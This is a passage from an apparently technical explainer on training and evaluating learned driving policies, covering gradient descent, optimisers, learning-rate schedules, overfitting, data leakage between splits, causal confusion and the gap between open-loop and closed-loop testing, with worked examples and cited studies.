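On 185 simulated scenes, the repair raised VaVAM's overall driving score from 18.1 to 31.0 out of 100, and the scores of the four other policies tested by 1.6 to 5.6 points. Much of VaVAM's gain came from the comfort part of the score, which rose from 14 to 97, while the part for avoiding collisions rose only from 52 to 54. In a second simulator, whose score doesn't include comfort, VaVAM's score still more than doubled, from 11.0 to 24.5. The car was at fault in a collision in 15.2% of scenes, down from 18.0%, but it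 left the road in 29.7%, up from 28.0%.

Simpler smoothing also helped. On a subset of the scenes, VaVAM scored 23.1 without repair, 31.7 when each point in the middle became an average of its neighbours, and 39.6 with the full method. All five alternatives tested beat no repair, but their scores ranged from 27.8 to 34.8, so the choice of formula mattered. Smoothing can't correct a path that leads to the wrong place. The method ignores other road users and can't add a stop that the policy failed to plan. Its gain fell from 36.2 points on easy scenes to 1.2 on hard ones and 2.7 on extreme ones.

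## Reducing the error step by step

After developers choose a loss function, a training program reduces the loss by repeating the same steps thousands or millions of times. It runs the model on recorded examples, computes the loss and its gradient, and changes the parameters slightly. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases.

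### The update rule

For a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters, the loss changes by roughly the gradient times the change:

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)\cdot\Delta$$

Among all changes of the same length, the one that points directly against the gradient lowers the loss most. Gradient descent therefore uses the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

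where $\eta$ is the step size, also called the learning rate.

Take a lane-keeping controller with a single parameter $w$, which steers by $w$ times the lane offset. Positive offsets are to the right of the lane's centre, and positive angles steer right. At offsets of 0.5, −0.5 and 1.0 metres, the driver steered −1, 1 and −2 degrees. The controller's errors are $0.5(w+2)$, $-0.5(w+2)$ and $w+2$, so the mean squared error is

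$$L(w) = \frac{0.25 + 0.25 + 1}{3}\,(w+2)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w+2)^2$$

and its gradient is $w+2$. Starting from $w=0$, two step sizes give very different results:

| Update | $w$, step size 0.5 | Loss | $w$, step size 2.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 10.1 |
| 3 | −1.75 | 0.031 | −8.75 | 22.8 |

Each update multiplies the distance from the best value, −2, by $1-\eta$. A step size of 0.5 halves the distance, while a step size of 2.5 makes it grow by half and change sign, so $w$ jumps back and forth across −2. For a loss with curvature $a$ (the rate at which its slope changes), the factor is $1-\eta a$, and training diverges when $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$. The curvature here is 1, so the step size must be below 2. If the developers recorded the offsets in centimetres instead of metres, the curvature would be 10,000 and the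 limit 0.0002, which is one reason to put inputs on a similar scale before training.

In a neural network, the curvature changes as the parameters do. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained image classifiers and tracked the largest curvature in any direction. It rose until it reached $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then stayed near that limit. The loss then fluctuated between updates but kept falling over longer periods. One network needed 3,700 updates instead of 1,000 when the step size was small enough to avoid this regime altogether. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains that such training doesn't diverge because the oscillation itself pushes the parameters towards regions with less curvature. A brief rise in the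 loss is therefore no reason to abandon a run, although both papers mainly studied training that uses every example in each update.

### Backpropagation

For a network the size of DAVE-2, finding the slopes by changing one parameter at a time would take about 250,000 extra runs for every update. Backpropagation finds them all in one backward pass, which takes a similar amount of computation to a forward pass.

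A two-layer network is enough to show the method. Let the lane offset $x$ feed two hidden units, whose outputs combine into a steering angle $p$:

$$h_1 = \max(0, a_1x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, a_2x), \qquad p = b_1h_1 + b_2h_2$$

Suppose $a_1=0.5$, $a_2=-0.5$, $b_1=-1$ and $b_2=1$. At an offset of 1 metre, $h_1$ is 0.5, $h_2$ is 0 and the network steers −0.5 degrees. The driver steered −2, so the squared error is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. Its slope with respect to the output is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The chain rule multiplies this by the slope of each operation on the way back to a parameter:

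$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_1} = 3\,h_1 = 1.5, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_1} = 3\,b_1\,x = -3$$

With a step size of 0.1, $b_1$ becomes −1.15 and $a_1$ becomes 0.8. The network now steers −0.92 degrees, and the squared error falls to 1.17. The second unit had no effect on this output, so both of its slopes are zero and its parameters stay the same. They change when the program reaches the example to the left of the centre.

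In a deeper network, the program continues backwards and multiplies the slope by another factor at each layer. If 20 layers each contribute a factor of 0.5, the slope at the first layer is about a millionth of the slope at the output, so the first layers hardly change during training.

### Mini-batches, momentum and Adam

It would be slow to compute the gradient over all 36,000 frames from an hour of driving for each update. Programs usually update the parameters using a random mini-batch of, say, 64 frames. One pass through the recordings, called an epoch, then gives 563 updates instead of one. The mini-batch gradient is correct on average but noisy. At $w=0$ in the one-parameter example, the slopes from the three examples are 1, 1 and 4, and the full gradient is their mean, 2. The noise makes the loss curve jagged. Mini-batches also often miss rare events. If one frame in 1,000 shows braking,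 about 94% of batches of 64 contain none.

Momentum smooths the updates by adding a fraction $\beta$, often 0.9, of the previous update direction:

$$u_{t+1} = \beta u_t + \nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,u_{t+1}$$

When $\beta$ is 0.9, slopes that keep the same sign build up to as much as ten times their size, while slopes that alternate in sign largely cancel. Too much momentum makes the parameter overshoot the minimum. In the one-parameter example with a step size of 0.5, the loss falls from 2 to 0.5 and then to 0.08, but rises to 1.07 on the next step. Momentum also raises the limit on the step size, from 2 to 3.8 in this example, so the run that diverged at 2.5 would eventually converge.

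Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, went further and gave each parameter its own effective step size. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the slope $g$ and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \quad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2, \quad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Adam's suggested settings are $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides $m$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v$ by $1-\beta_2^t$ to get $\hat m$ and $\hat v$. On the first update, $\hat m$ equals the slope and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value, so a parameter moves by almost exactly 0.001 whether its slope is 2 or 0.002. Later steps rarely exceed that by much, so the one-parameter controller would need roughly 2,000 updates to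 get from 0 to −2.

Multiplying the whole loss by ten changes almost nothing under Adam, unlike under plain gradient descent. This insensitivity to scale also helps with rare events. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, give a simple case in which each kind of example depends on its own parameter. If a kind makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, each gradient descent update multiplies the error in its parameter by $1-\eta\pi$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose braking makes up 0.1% of frames and the step size is 1. The parameter for ordinary frames is almost right after one update, but the braking parameter still has 37% of its error after 1,000. A much larger step size would make the ordinary parameter diverge. Under Adam, $\pi$ cancels out of the update, so in this simple case rarity doesn't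 slow the correction.

Kunstner and colleagues also tested this on images of handwritten digits. Half of the images belonged to ten common classes, and the other half to about 10,000 classes with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam reduced the loss on both. Rare examples make up a far smaller share of driving recordings, so the same failure could occur there with hardly any effect on the average loss.

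Adam's steps don't necessarily shrink near the best parameters, so with a fixed step size, the loss may hover slightly above its minimum.

### Changing the step size during training

Large steps make fast progress early on, and small steps settle more precisely at the end. A schedule changes the step size during training to get both. A common one raises it from near zero over the first updates, called warm-up, and then lowers it along half a cosine wave:

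$$\eta_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_{\max}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $t$ counts updates after warm-up, and $T$ is the total number of these updates. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) used this kind of schedule to train two driving planners in *ContinualDrive*, with a peak learning rate of 0.0001 and 256 examples per update. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each update.

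Without warm-up, the loss may spike in the first few hundred updates. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) recommends a higher step size and a longer warm-up when the batch becomes much larger. If the step size falls too early, the parameters can barely move and the loss levels off. This problem is easier to miss than a spike because it looks as if training has finished.

### Local minima and saddle points

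At a local minimum, no small change in the parameters lowers the loss, although a better setting exists elsewhere. Suppose both hidden units in the two-layer network start with positive values of $a$. Both output zero whenever the car is left of the centre, so the example at −0.5 metres has no effect on any parameter. Training can fit the other two examples perfectly and stop at a loss of 0.33. The car then steers back from the right but never from the left. Developers can check for this problem by training again from different starting values and seeing whether the final loss changes.

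At a saddle point the slopes are also zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If the one-parameter controller uses a product $ab$ in place of $w$, its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab+2)^2$. Both slopes are zero at $a=b=0$, where the loss is 2, but giving $a$ and $b$ small values with opposite signs lowers it. Starting from $a=0.01$ and $b=-0.01$ with a step size of 0.1, the loss is still 1.99 after 10 updates, when training would probably seem to have failed, but it falls to 1.73 after 20 and 0.07 after 30.

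Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argue in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points are a more common obstacle than local minima in large networks. A point is a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction, and at a high loss this becomes very unlikely as the number of parameters grows. Their argument comes from the theory of random functions, but they also found the pattern in small networks trained on shrunken images.

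More recent work describes training as a series of such plateaus. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), networks that start with small weights pass from one saddle point to the next, and their loss curves alternate between long flat stretches and sharp drops. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) find that mini-batch noise does not fundamentally change this pattern, although they studied simplified networks whose output is a linear function of the input.

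### Reading the training log

A useful log records the loss, the step size and the overall size of the gradient at regular intervals. It also records the loss separately for important groups of examples, such as braking, sharp turns and offsets to each side, and lists the frames with the largest errors. It includes the loss on held-out data to check for overfitting.

When training diverges, the loss grows over many updates until the numbers are too large for the computer to store. The first remedy is a smaller step size. A single spike that soon disappears may be the oscillation described above or may come from one batch with bad labels, so developers should look at the frames in that batch.

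When a loss stalls, the size of the gradient helps identify the cause. With a step size of exactly 2, the one-parameter controller jumps between 0 and −4 forever. Its loss and the size of its slope both stay at 2, so the step size is too large. Near the saddle point, the loss is also almost 2, but the slopes start at about 0.02. A smaller step size would slow the escape, so it is better to wait, add momentum or start from larger weights.

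The average loss can also fall while a rare class gets worse. Suppose 99% of frames are ordinary and 1% show braking, and both groups start with a loss of 1. If the ordinary loss falls to 0.2 and the braking loss rises to 5, the average falls to about 0.25.

Early in training, networks often get worse at recognizing rare examples. In the experiments of *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), the share of rare examples that the networks recognized fell to zero during the first epochs and then rose. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) relates the effect to the angle between the two classes' gradients. With 99 ordinary frames for every braking frame and gradients of equal size, an update raises the braking loss whenever the angle exceeds about 90.6 degrees, so this happens even when the gradients conflict only slightly.

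*When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) describes a later phase in which the model catches up on the rare class. Training may end before this phase, perhaps because of early stopping. Weighting the rare examples more heavily can prevent the early rise in their loss. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) describes a test with two common and two rare classes of handwritten digits. The rare classes' loss rose at first under the ordinary loss function, but fell together with the common classes' loss under a weighted one.

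### What convergence establishes

Training has converged when further updates no longer change the loss much. If the loss is also low, the model has a small average error on the recorded examples. But the loss can level off while it is still high, for example at a saddle point or when the step size is close to zero.

Nor does a low average give a useful limit on the worst error. If the average loss over $M$ examples is $\bar\ell$ and no loss is negative, the most that follows for any one example is

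$$\ell_{\max} \le M\,\bar\ell$$

With 36,000 frames and a mean squared error of 0.01, one frame could have a squared error of 360, which is an error of about 19 degrees. Developers can find the largest error in the recorded frames by checking all of them, but errors could be larger in situations nobody recorded.

A zero gradient means only that the slopes from different examples cancel. If some examples pass safely to the left of an obstacle and others to the right, the slopes of the squared error can cancel at the average of the two paths, which leads into the obstacle.

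### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Developers rarely start every training run from random parameters. In fine-tuning, they continue the same loop from a trained model on new examples, usually with a small step size. This takes less computation than starting again, but the new loss does not measure earlier skills unless the developers include old examples.

Suppose the one-parameter controller has reached $w=-2$ and the developers fine-tune it for a faster road, where the driver steered half as much at each offset. The new loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$. Three updates with a step size of 0.5 take $w$ to −1.125 and cut the new loss from 0.5 to 0.008, but they raise the loss on the old road from 0 to 0.38. Adding the old examples back with a weight of 0.25, a method called replay, moves the value of $w$ that minimizes the combined loss to −1.2, where the old loss is 0.32. A single parameter can't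 suit both roads. A large network that receives the speed as an input could learn both, but only if the training data keep including both.

Li and colleagues measured this kind of damage in two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. They fine-tuned each on seven groups of nuPlan recordings, one group after another, and compared the results with the original planner in closed-loop simulation. The scores run from 0 to 1:

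| Planner | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| All parameters fine-tuned | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Only small added layers trained | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Added layers, with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |

The fully fine-tuned PlanTF failed 19 of the 32 test scenarios that the original passed, and passed only four that the original had failed. No method measurably improved on the original planner in the main comparison. Replay seemed to preserve Diffusion Planner's score on these 56 scenarios, but on a larger set of 630 the score fell slightly, from 0.851 to 0.820.

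Most of Diffusion Planner's increase in error came from training on one group, labelled "stationary". In the version with added layers, this training raised the average path error on the other six groups by 8.2 metres. Replay removed almost all of this increase. When the stationary group came earlier in the sequence, the next update largely reversed the increase, so the final score depended heavily on the order of the groups.

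PlanTF's decline had a different pattern. Over its 12 runs, its score on a group was 0.130 below the original's immediately after training on that group and 0.135 below at the end. Later updates had erased little on average, so most of the decline wasn't forgetting in the usual sense. In six of the 12 runs, the final planner matched the recorded paths better than the original did, as fine-tuning was meant to achieve, but it drove worse in all 12.

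Forgetting can also affect what a model recognizes. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested driving models built from vision-language models, which learn from images and text before any training on driving. On 1,000 rare scenes, the fine-tuned models' scores for reporting noteworthy objects were 30–74% of those of the general models they came from. One general model, Qwen2.5VL-3B, scored 36.8 out of 100 before fine-tuning and 23.6 after all its parameters were fine-tuned. With LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, it scored 23.8, so leaving the original parameters unchanged brought almost no benefit. A language model judged the written answers, and some of the drop may reflect a change in what the models mention rather than what they can detect.

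Mao and colleagues raised this model's score to 29.0 with the best method they tried, which selects among several sets of added parameters according to the scene. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its method reduced forgetting of individual driving cases by 41% compared with reinforcement learning that changes the whole planner.

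## Finding and limiting overfitting

A training loss near zero can mean that the model drives like the expert, or only that it has memorized the recordings. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. To detect overfitting, developers keep some recordings out of training and measure the loss on them afterwards.

### The gap between old and new examples

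The size of the problem is the difference between two losses:

$$\text{gap} = L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{train}}$$

$L_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the training examples, and $L_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on new examples from the same source. Developers estimate $L_{\text{new}}$ by averaging the loss on held-out data.

Suppose a driver steers about −2 degrees for every metre of lane offset, with small random variations. At offsets of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 metres, the recorded angles are 1.3, −0.3, −0.7 and −2.3 degrees. The one-parameter controller fits these best with $w = -2.2$. A cubic curve has four parameters and can pass through all four points. Two held-out examples, at −0.25 and 0.75 metres, have angles of 0.5 and −1.5 degrees:

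| Model | Mean squared error in training | Mean squared error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 0.075 | 0.0125 |
| Cubic curve | 0 | 0.09 |

The cubic has a lower error on the training examples but a higher error on the new ones, because it has fitted the driver's random variations. Its predictions are much worse outside the recorded range. At 1.5 metres it predicts a steering angle of −7.5 degrees, where the driver would steer about −3.

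The simpler model's held-out error is below its training error only because the two new examples happen to contain no variation. Small held-out sets are unreliable because of such chance effects. If the losses on $n$ independent examples have a standard deviation of $s$, their average is typically off by about $s/\sqrt{n}$. With $s = 0.5$ and 3,600 frames, that is 0.008. But frames from the same drive resemble each other, so they aren't independent. If the 3,600 frames come from ten drives and the loss varies mainly from drive to drive, the uncertainty is closer to $0.5/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.16.

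Developers usually keep two held-out sets. They use validation data for choices during development, such as when to stop training, and don't use the test data until the end. Choosing the model with the best validation score also favors models that scored well by luck. If 20 models are equally good and each measured loss has a random error of about 0.01, the lowest of the 20 will be about 0.019 too low on average. Public benchmarks become less reliable in a similar way as developers tune their models to them.

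### Splitting by drive and by place

At 36 km/h, a car moves one metre in a tenth of a second, so consecutive frames are nearly identical. If developers hold out a random 10% of the frames, 99% of the held-out frames will have an adjacent frame in the training set. A program that copies the label of the most similar training image would then score very well, even though it might be useless on another street. Developers should therefore assign whole drives to one set or the other.

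Training and test sets can still overlap if two drives follow the same road. According to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), the standard splits of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public collections of driving recordings, separate the sets by time but not by place. The splits were designed for recognition of moving objects, where this overlap matters less, but researchers later used them for models that map lanes and kerbs from the car's sensor data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review, reports that these models' scores dropped significantly once the sets no longer shared locations.

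Planning models have the same problem. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares models trained on an original split with models trained on a split by location. In one left turn, the models from the original split stayed close to the paths of the training drives and completed the turn safely. The models from the location split, whose training data did not include the junction, turned too far left and went off the road. The models from the original split also drew parts of the road that were not visible in any camera image. Two of them use only the current frame, so this is hard to explain unless they learned the road from training drives through the same spot, though the example is only one scene.

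Splitting the data by place means the model can't train on the streets kept for testing. If a robotaxi will only ever serve streets in its training data, a split by date is closer to its actual work, because the robotaxi can legitimately benefit from having seen those streets. However, that test doesn't measure how well it would drive in a new city.

Some leaks are accidental, for example when the same clip enters a collection twice. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes a check that gives similar images similar short fingerprints and looks for matches between the sets. Such a check should catch near copies, but it could easily miss the same junction filmed from another lane or in the rain.

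### What limits overfitting, and what it costs

The easiest remedy is to stop training early. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues used a typical rule for policies in the CARLA simulator in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Every 20,000 updates, they measured the error on two hours of validation driving, and they stopped training once it had risen at three checks.

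Early stopping limits overfitting because gradient descent is slow in directions where the loss has little curvature. With a step size of 0.5, ten updates leave 0.1% of the distance to the best value where the curvature is 1, but 95% where it is 0.01. Patterns common to most of the recordings tend to produce high curvature, while the quirks of a few frames tend to produce low curvature, so a model has learned few of the quirks when training stops early. It may also have learned too little about emergency braking and other rare events.

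Weight decay has a similar effect. It adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Along a direction with curvature $a$, the penalty shrinks the best value to $a/(a+\lambda)$ of its unpenalized value. With $\lambda = 0.1$, 91% of the value remains where the curvature is 1, and 9% where it is 0.01. The penalty also shrinks parameters that were already right. With curvature 1, a controller that should have $w=-2$ ends up with $w=-1.82$, so it steers slightly too little at every offset.

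Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each update and scales up the others to compensate. After training, all units stay on. If the right output is 2 and each unit has an independent 50% chance of dropping out, a single unit that supplies the whole output produces either 0 or 4, with an average squared error of 4. If four units supply a quarter each, the average squared error is only 1. Dropout therefore favours networks that combine several clues over networks that depend on one. Codevilla and colleagues found a rate of 50% in one layer important for driving performance. At higher rates their models underfitted, failing to fit even the training examples well.

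Data augmentation adds altered copies of the recordings, such as images with changed brightness or mirrored images with the steering angle reversed. Its value depends on how well the developers judge which differences shouldn't matter. Mirroring a street, for example, puts traffic on the wrong side and makes signs unreadable. The shifted views used for ALVINN and DAVE-2 needed new steering labels, and errors in those labels would have taught the networks to steer wrongly. Codevilla and colleagues found augmentation less important than earlier work had reported, although their recordings already contained deliberate steering disturbances.

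All of these methods use only the existing recordings. Collecting more varied recordings can add situations the model hasn't been trained on, such as a new kind of junction, but it is expensive because someone has to find those situations. Recording another ninety hours on the same roads costs nearly as much and may add very little.

### Larger models do not always overfit more

As a model grows, its held-out error often falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. The long-standing textbook claim that a model with more parameters overfits more therefore holds only up to a point.

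The cubic curve above is at the critical size, with four parameters for four examples. Only one cubic passes through all four points, and it has to swing about to reach them. A small neural network with more parameters than examples can fit the same points in many ways. One way is to join them with straight lines, which happens to give exactly the right angles at both held-out offsets. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find gentler curves like this, but is not guaranteed to.

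The appendix to *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* compares driving networks of different depths. A network with 8 convolutional layers was too small and mostly learned to stand still at traffic lights. Networks with 18 and 34 layers drove better, but one with 50 layers did notably worse. Developers have to measure overfitting because they can't determine it from the parameter count.

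### Shortcuts

Held-out data reveal overfitting because the quirks a model memorizes from its training data don't recur in new recordings. Relying on a misleading clue that does recur is a different fault, which held-out data from the same source will not reveal.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera that can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model can get a low loss by braking when the light is on, and the loss will be just as low on held-out drives, where the light also comes on with the brake. But when the model drives the car, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so a model that waits for the light never brakes. If the developers cover the dashboard, the model drives better even though it has less information. The paper calls the general problem causal confusion, because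 the model treats an effect of the expert's action as the cause of that action.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, they marked the player's previous action on the screen, which lowered the loss on held-out demonstrations but worsened the score in actual play. They also cite another team's driving test in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions had a better held-out score than one without them (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied too much for their exact ratio to mean much, but the policy without past positions did better on every driving measure.

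Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, study a common form of causal confusion, in which the policy infers the driver's previous action from earlier observations and repeats it. If a driver waits at a red light for 300 frames and then accelerates for 100, such a policy is wrong on only one of the 400 frames, but it would never move off if it were driving the car itself.

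Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots, giving each policy the current and previous observations. In all six cases, the policy's actions were easier to predict from its own past actions than the expert's were. The team then trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, given the current action, and trained the policy to make that prediction fail. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the policy trained this way had a held-out error of 0.00948, over ten times the ordinary policy's 0.00089, but it earned a reward of 683, compared with the ordinary policy's 293. Further restricting the information inside the network raised the reward to 1,086, still well below the expert's 1,780.

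Removing history altogether is a poor solution, because a single image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. Even with the copying problem, the ordinary policy with history did better than one without it in five of the six tasks. Hiding the history at random, much as ChauffeurNet did with past positions, gave worse results than leaving it intact in five of the six tasks. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the previous action was spread over many inputs in their tasks, whereas ChauffeurNet had it in one place. Their own method had not yet significantly improved policies that work from images, the case that matters most for cars.

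Identifying the right inputs generally takes more than the recordings. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then found the best subset by asking the expert about situations where the policies disagreed or by letting the policies act. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids questioning the expert by controlling the state in which the system starts. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never hides an input that influences the expert. It demonstrates the method on two control tasks that are much simpler than driving in traffic.

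### Equal scores, different models

If a model fits the recordings better by using a shortcut, retraining will probably produce the same shortcut. But often the right clue and the wrong one fit the recordings equally well, and which one the model uses depends on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores.

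Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. On ordinary held-out images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then tested the same classifiers on altered images. On heavily pixelated ones, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted how it would rank on altered ones.

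None of this work involved driving, but the same tests can be used on driving models. D'Amour and colleagues recommend checking groups of examples separately, testing on data that differ in a known way, and changing one thing in an input to see whether the output changes as it should. For a braking model, a developer could paint out the dashboard light in a recorded frame. If the model no longer brakes for the pedestrian in front of the car, it has been using the light. But such tests only cover faults that somebody has thought of.

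### Ten hours of driving against a hundred

The 2019 CARLA study put several of these problems together in driving. Codevilla and colleagues collected 100 hours of driving by a program that had access to the exact positions of all road users. All the driving took place in one simulated town in four kinds of weather. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours and had them drive to set destinations. A run failed if the car ran out of time or had a collision above a fixed severity. The appendix gives these success rates:

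| Test conditions | Traffic | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | None | 97% | 96% |
| | Regular | 83% | 87% |
| | Dense | 43% | 42% |
| New town and weather | None | 91% | 55% |
| | Regular | 57% | 43% |
| | Dense | 25% | 13% |

Training on ten times as much data made almost no difference in familiar conditions and worsened performance in unfamiliar ones. On the empty roads of the new town, the policy trained on 100 hours rarely crashed but ran out of time in 42% of runs, compared with 4% for the policy trained on 10 hours. Codevilla and colleagues describe an "inertia problem" in which the policy associates low speed with not accelerating, because a stationary car in the recordings nearly always stays stationary in the next frame. The share of runs that failed this way rose with the amount of data. The 100-hour policy also ran a smaller share of red lights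 than the 10-hour policy in familiar conditions (27% against 47%), but a larger share in the new town and weather (78% against 64%).

According to the paper, the extra hours added many more ordinary moments but little variety, because they came from the same few kilometres of road. The policies also reacted better to the car models and colours that were most common in the recordings.

The table supports only limited conclusions. In the new town with familiar weather, the two policies did about equally well, so new streets alone don't explain the drop. The results also depended on the starting weights. The policies in the table started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without this pretraining, 100 hours gave the best results, though these were still lower than the best results with pretraining.

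Chance also had a large effect. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same model 12 times with different seeds and report that the success rate could vary by up to 42% in dense traffic, or 38% when training started from ImageNet weights. Of two models trained on the same data with the same settings, one braked too little and ran into other cars, while the other kept stopping for no reason. A comparison between two single models can be badly misleading. The finding about data size is better supported, because the team repeated it over four training runs per size and 10 hours was still best in most scenarios.

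### When success rises with the validation loss

The recordings in that study were biased, so bias might explain all of its results. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, studied a case where they could rule out bias. They built OCBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in which a program supplies the demonstrations. To imitate some features of human demonstrations, the program moves smoothly, makes each movement depend on what came before, varies its grip, speed and strategy, and sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. Because the program can produce any number of demonstrations, the researchers could draw a small and a large sample from exactly the same distribution.

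Policies were trained by flow matching on two robot-arm tasks. The first was to place two blocks, with 30,000 demonstrations, and the second was to put away blocks and operate a drawer and a window, with 10,000. In both, the validation loss fell to a minimum and then kept rising, which is the standard sign of overfitting. However, the success rate generally did not fall, and it was substantially higher at the end of training than at the point where early stopping would have ended it.

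A second experiment compared training on 10,000 and 50,000 demonstrations for a one-block task, and on 10,000 and 30,000 for the drawer task, using four separately drawn samples of each size. The policies trained on the larger samples did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant.

Park and Levine consider three explanations:

- The flow-matching loss may be a poor measure. The squared error of the actions did follow success more closely, but it levelled off while success went on rising, and it didn't fully account for the harm from larger samples.
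- The network may be too small for the larger sample. A network four times the size, with 540 million parameters, showed the same reversal, so a lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation.
- Overfitting may keep the robot close to movements it has seen. A policy that nearly replays the most similar demonstration may drift less into unfamiliar situations. The researchers have not tested this directly.

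Another of their experiments gives some indirect support for the last idea. They trained four policies on the same information and changed only the scale of the inputs. The training and validation losses were almost identical, but the success rates differed considerably. They then measured each policy's error in the situations it reached, using a fresh plan from the demonstration program as the right answer. This error tracked success better than the validation error did, but it is still imperfect because it counts a different but equally good movement as a mistake.

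Park and Levine don't claim to have solved the puzzle, and their evidence comes from simulated manipulation, mostly with exact object positions instead of images. Replaying a similar demonstration may work well for a robot that always faces the same table, but a car meets new streets and other drivers, and a replayed turn could end on a pavement. The study does show that extra data can do some harm even when the sample is unbiased. However, it found only a small drop in performance, whereas the CARLA policies lost up to 35 percentage points, so Codevilla and colleagues may still be right to blame bias.

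### Using the validation loss

Validation loss is quick to compute and puts nobody at risk, so developers should keep measuring it. It is good at exposing faults in training. If it never falls, the labels may be misaligned with the images. If it is suspiciously close to the training loss, data may have leaked between the training and validation sets. It can also help to compare two runs that differ in one small respect, such as the step size, if the inputs, loss function and split are the same and the difference in validation loss is larger than the variation between seeds.

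Validation loss is much less suitable for deciding whether a policy should receive past positions, or which of several finished models drives best. In the driving and Hopper examples above, choosing by validation loss would have selected the worse policy. It also shouldn't be the only rule for stopping training. A sensible practice is to train with several seeds, save the model at regular intervals, including after validation loss reaches its minimum, and choose among the saved models by how well they drive in simulation. Where no simulator is available, the minimum on a split by place remains a reasonable default, because the evidence for training past it comes from robot arms.

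## Testing the model while it drives

Choosing the saved model that drives best requires closed-loop tests. These take far more computing and preparation than a comparison with recordings, so developers would like to skip them where they can. Research since 2018 offers little support for doing so.

### Equal errors, different drives

Suppose two models steer a car along a straight road at 10 m/s, where the front wheels should always point straight ahead. Each model outputs a new wheel angle ten times a second, with an average absolute error of half a degree. The first model is off by half a degree to a random side each time, while the second is always off by half a degree to the left.

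In an open-loop test the two models tie. Now let each of them drive a car whose axles are $L = 2.7$ metres apart. Over a distance $s$, a constant steering error of $\delta$ radians moves the car sideways by about

$$y \approx \frac{\delta\,s^2}{2L}$$

if the model makes no allowance for where the car has gone. After three seconds the second car is 1.45 metres left of the centre. A car 1.8 metres wide has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so it is well over the line. The first car's errors mostly cancel, and it is typically about 0.3 metres off.

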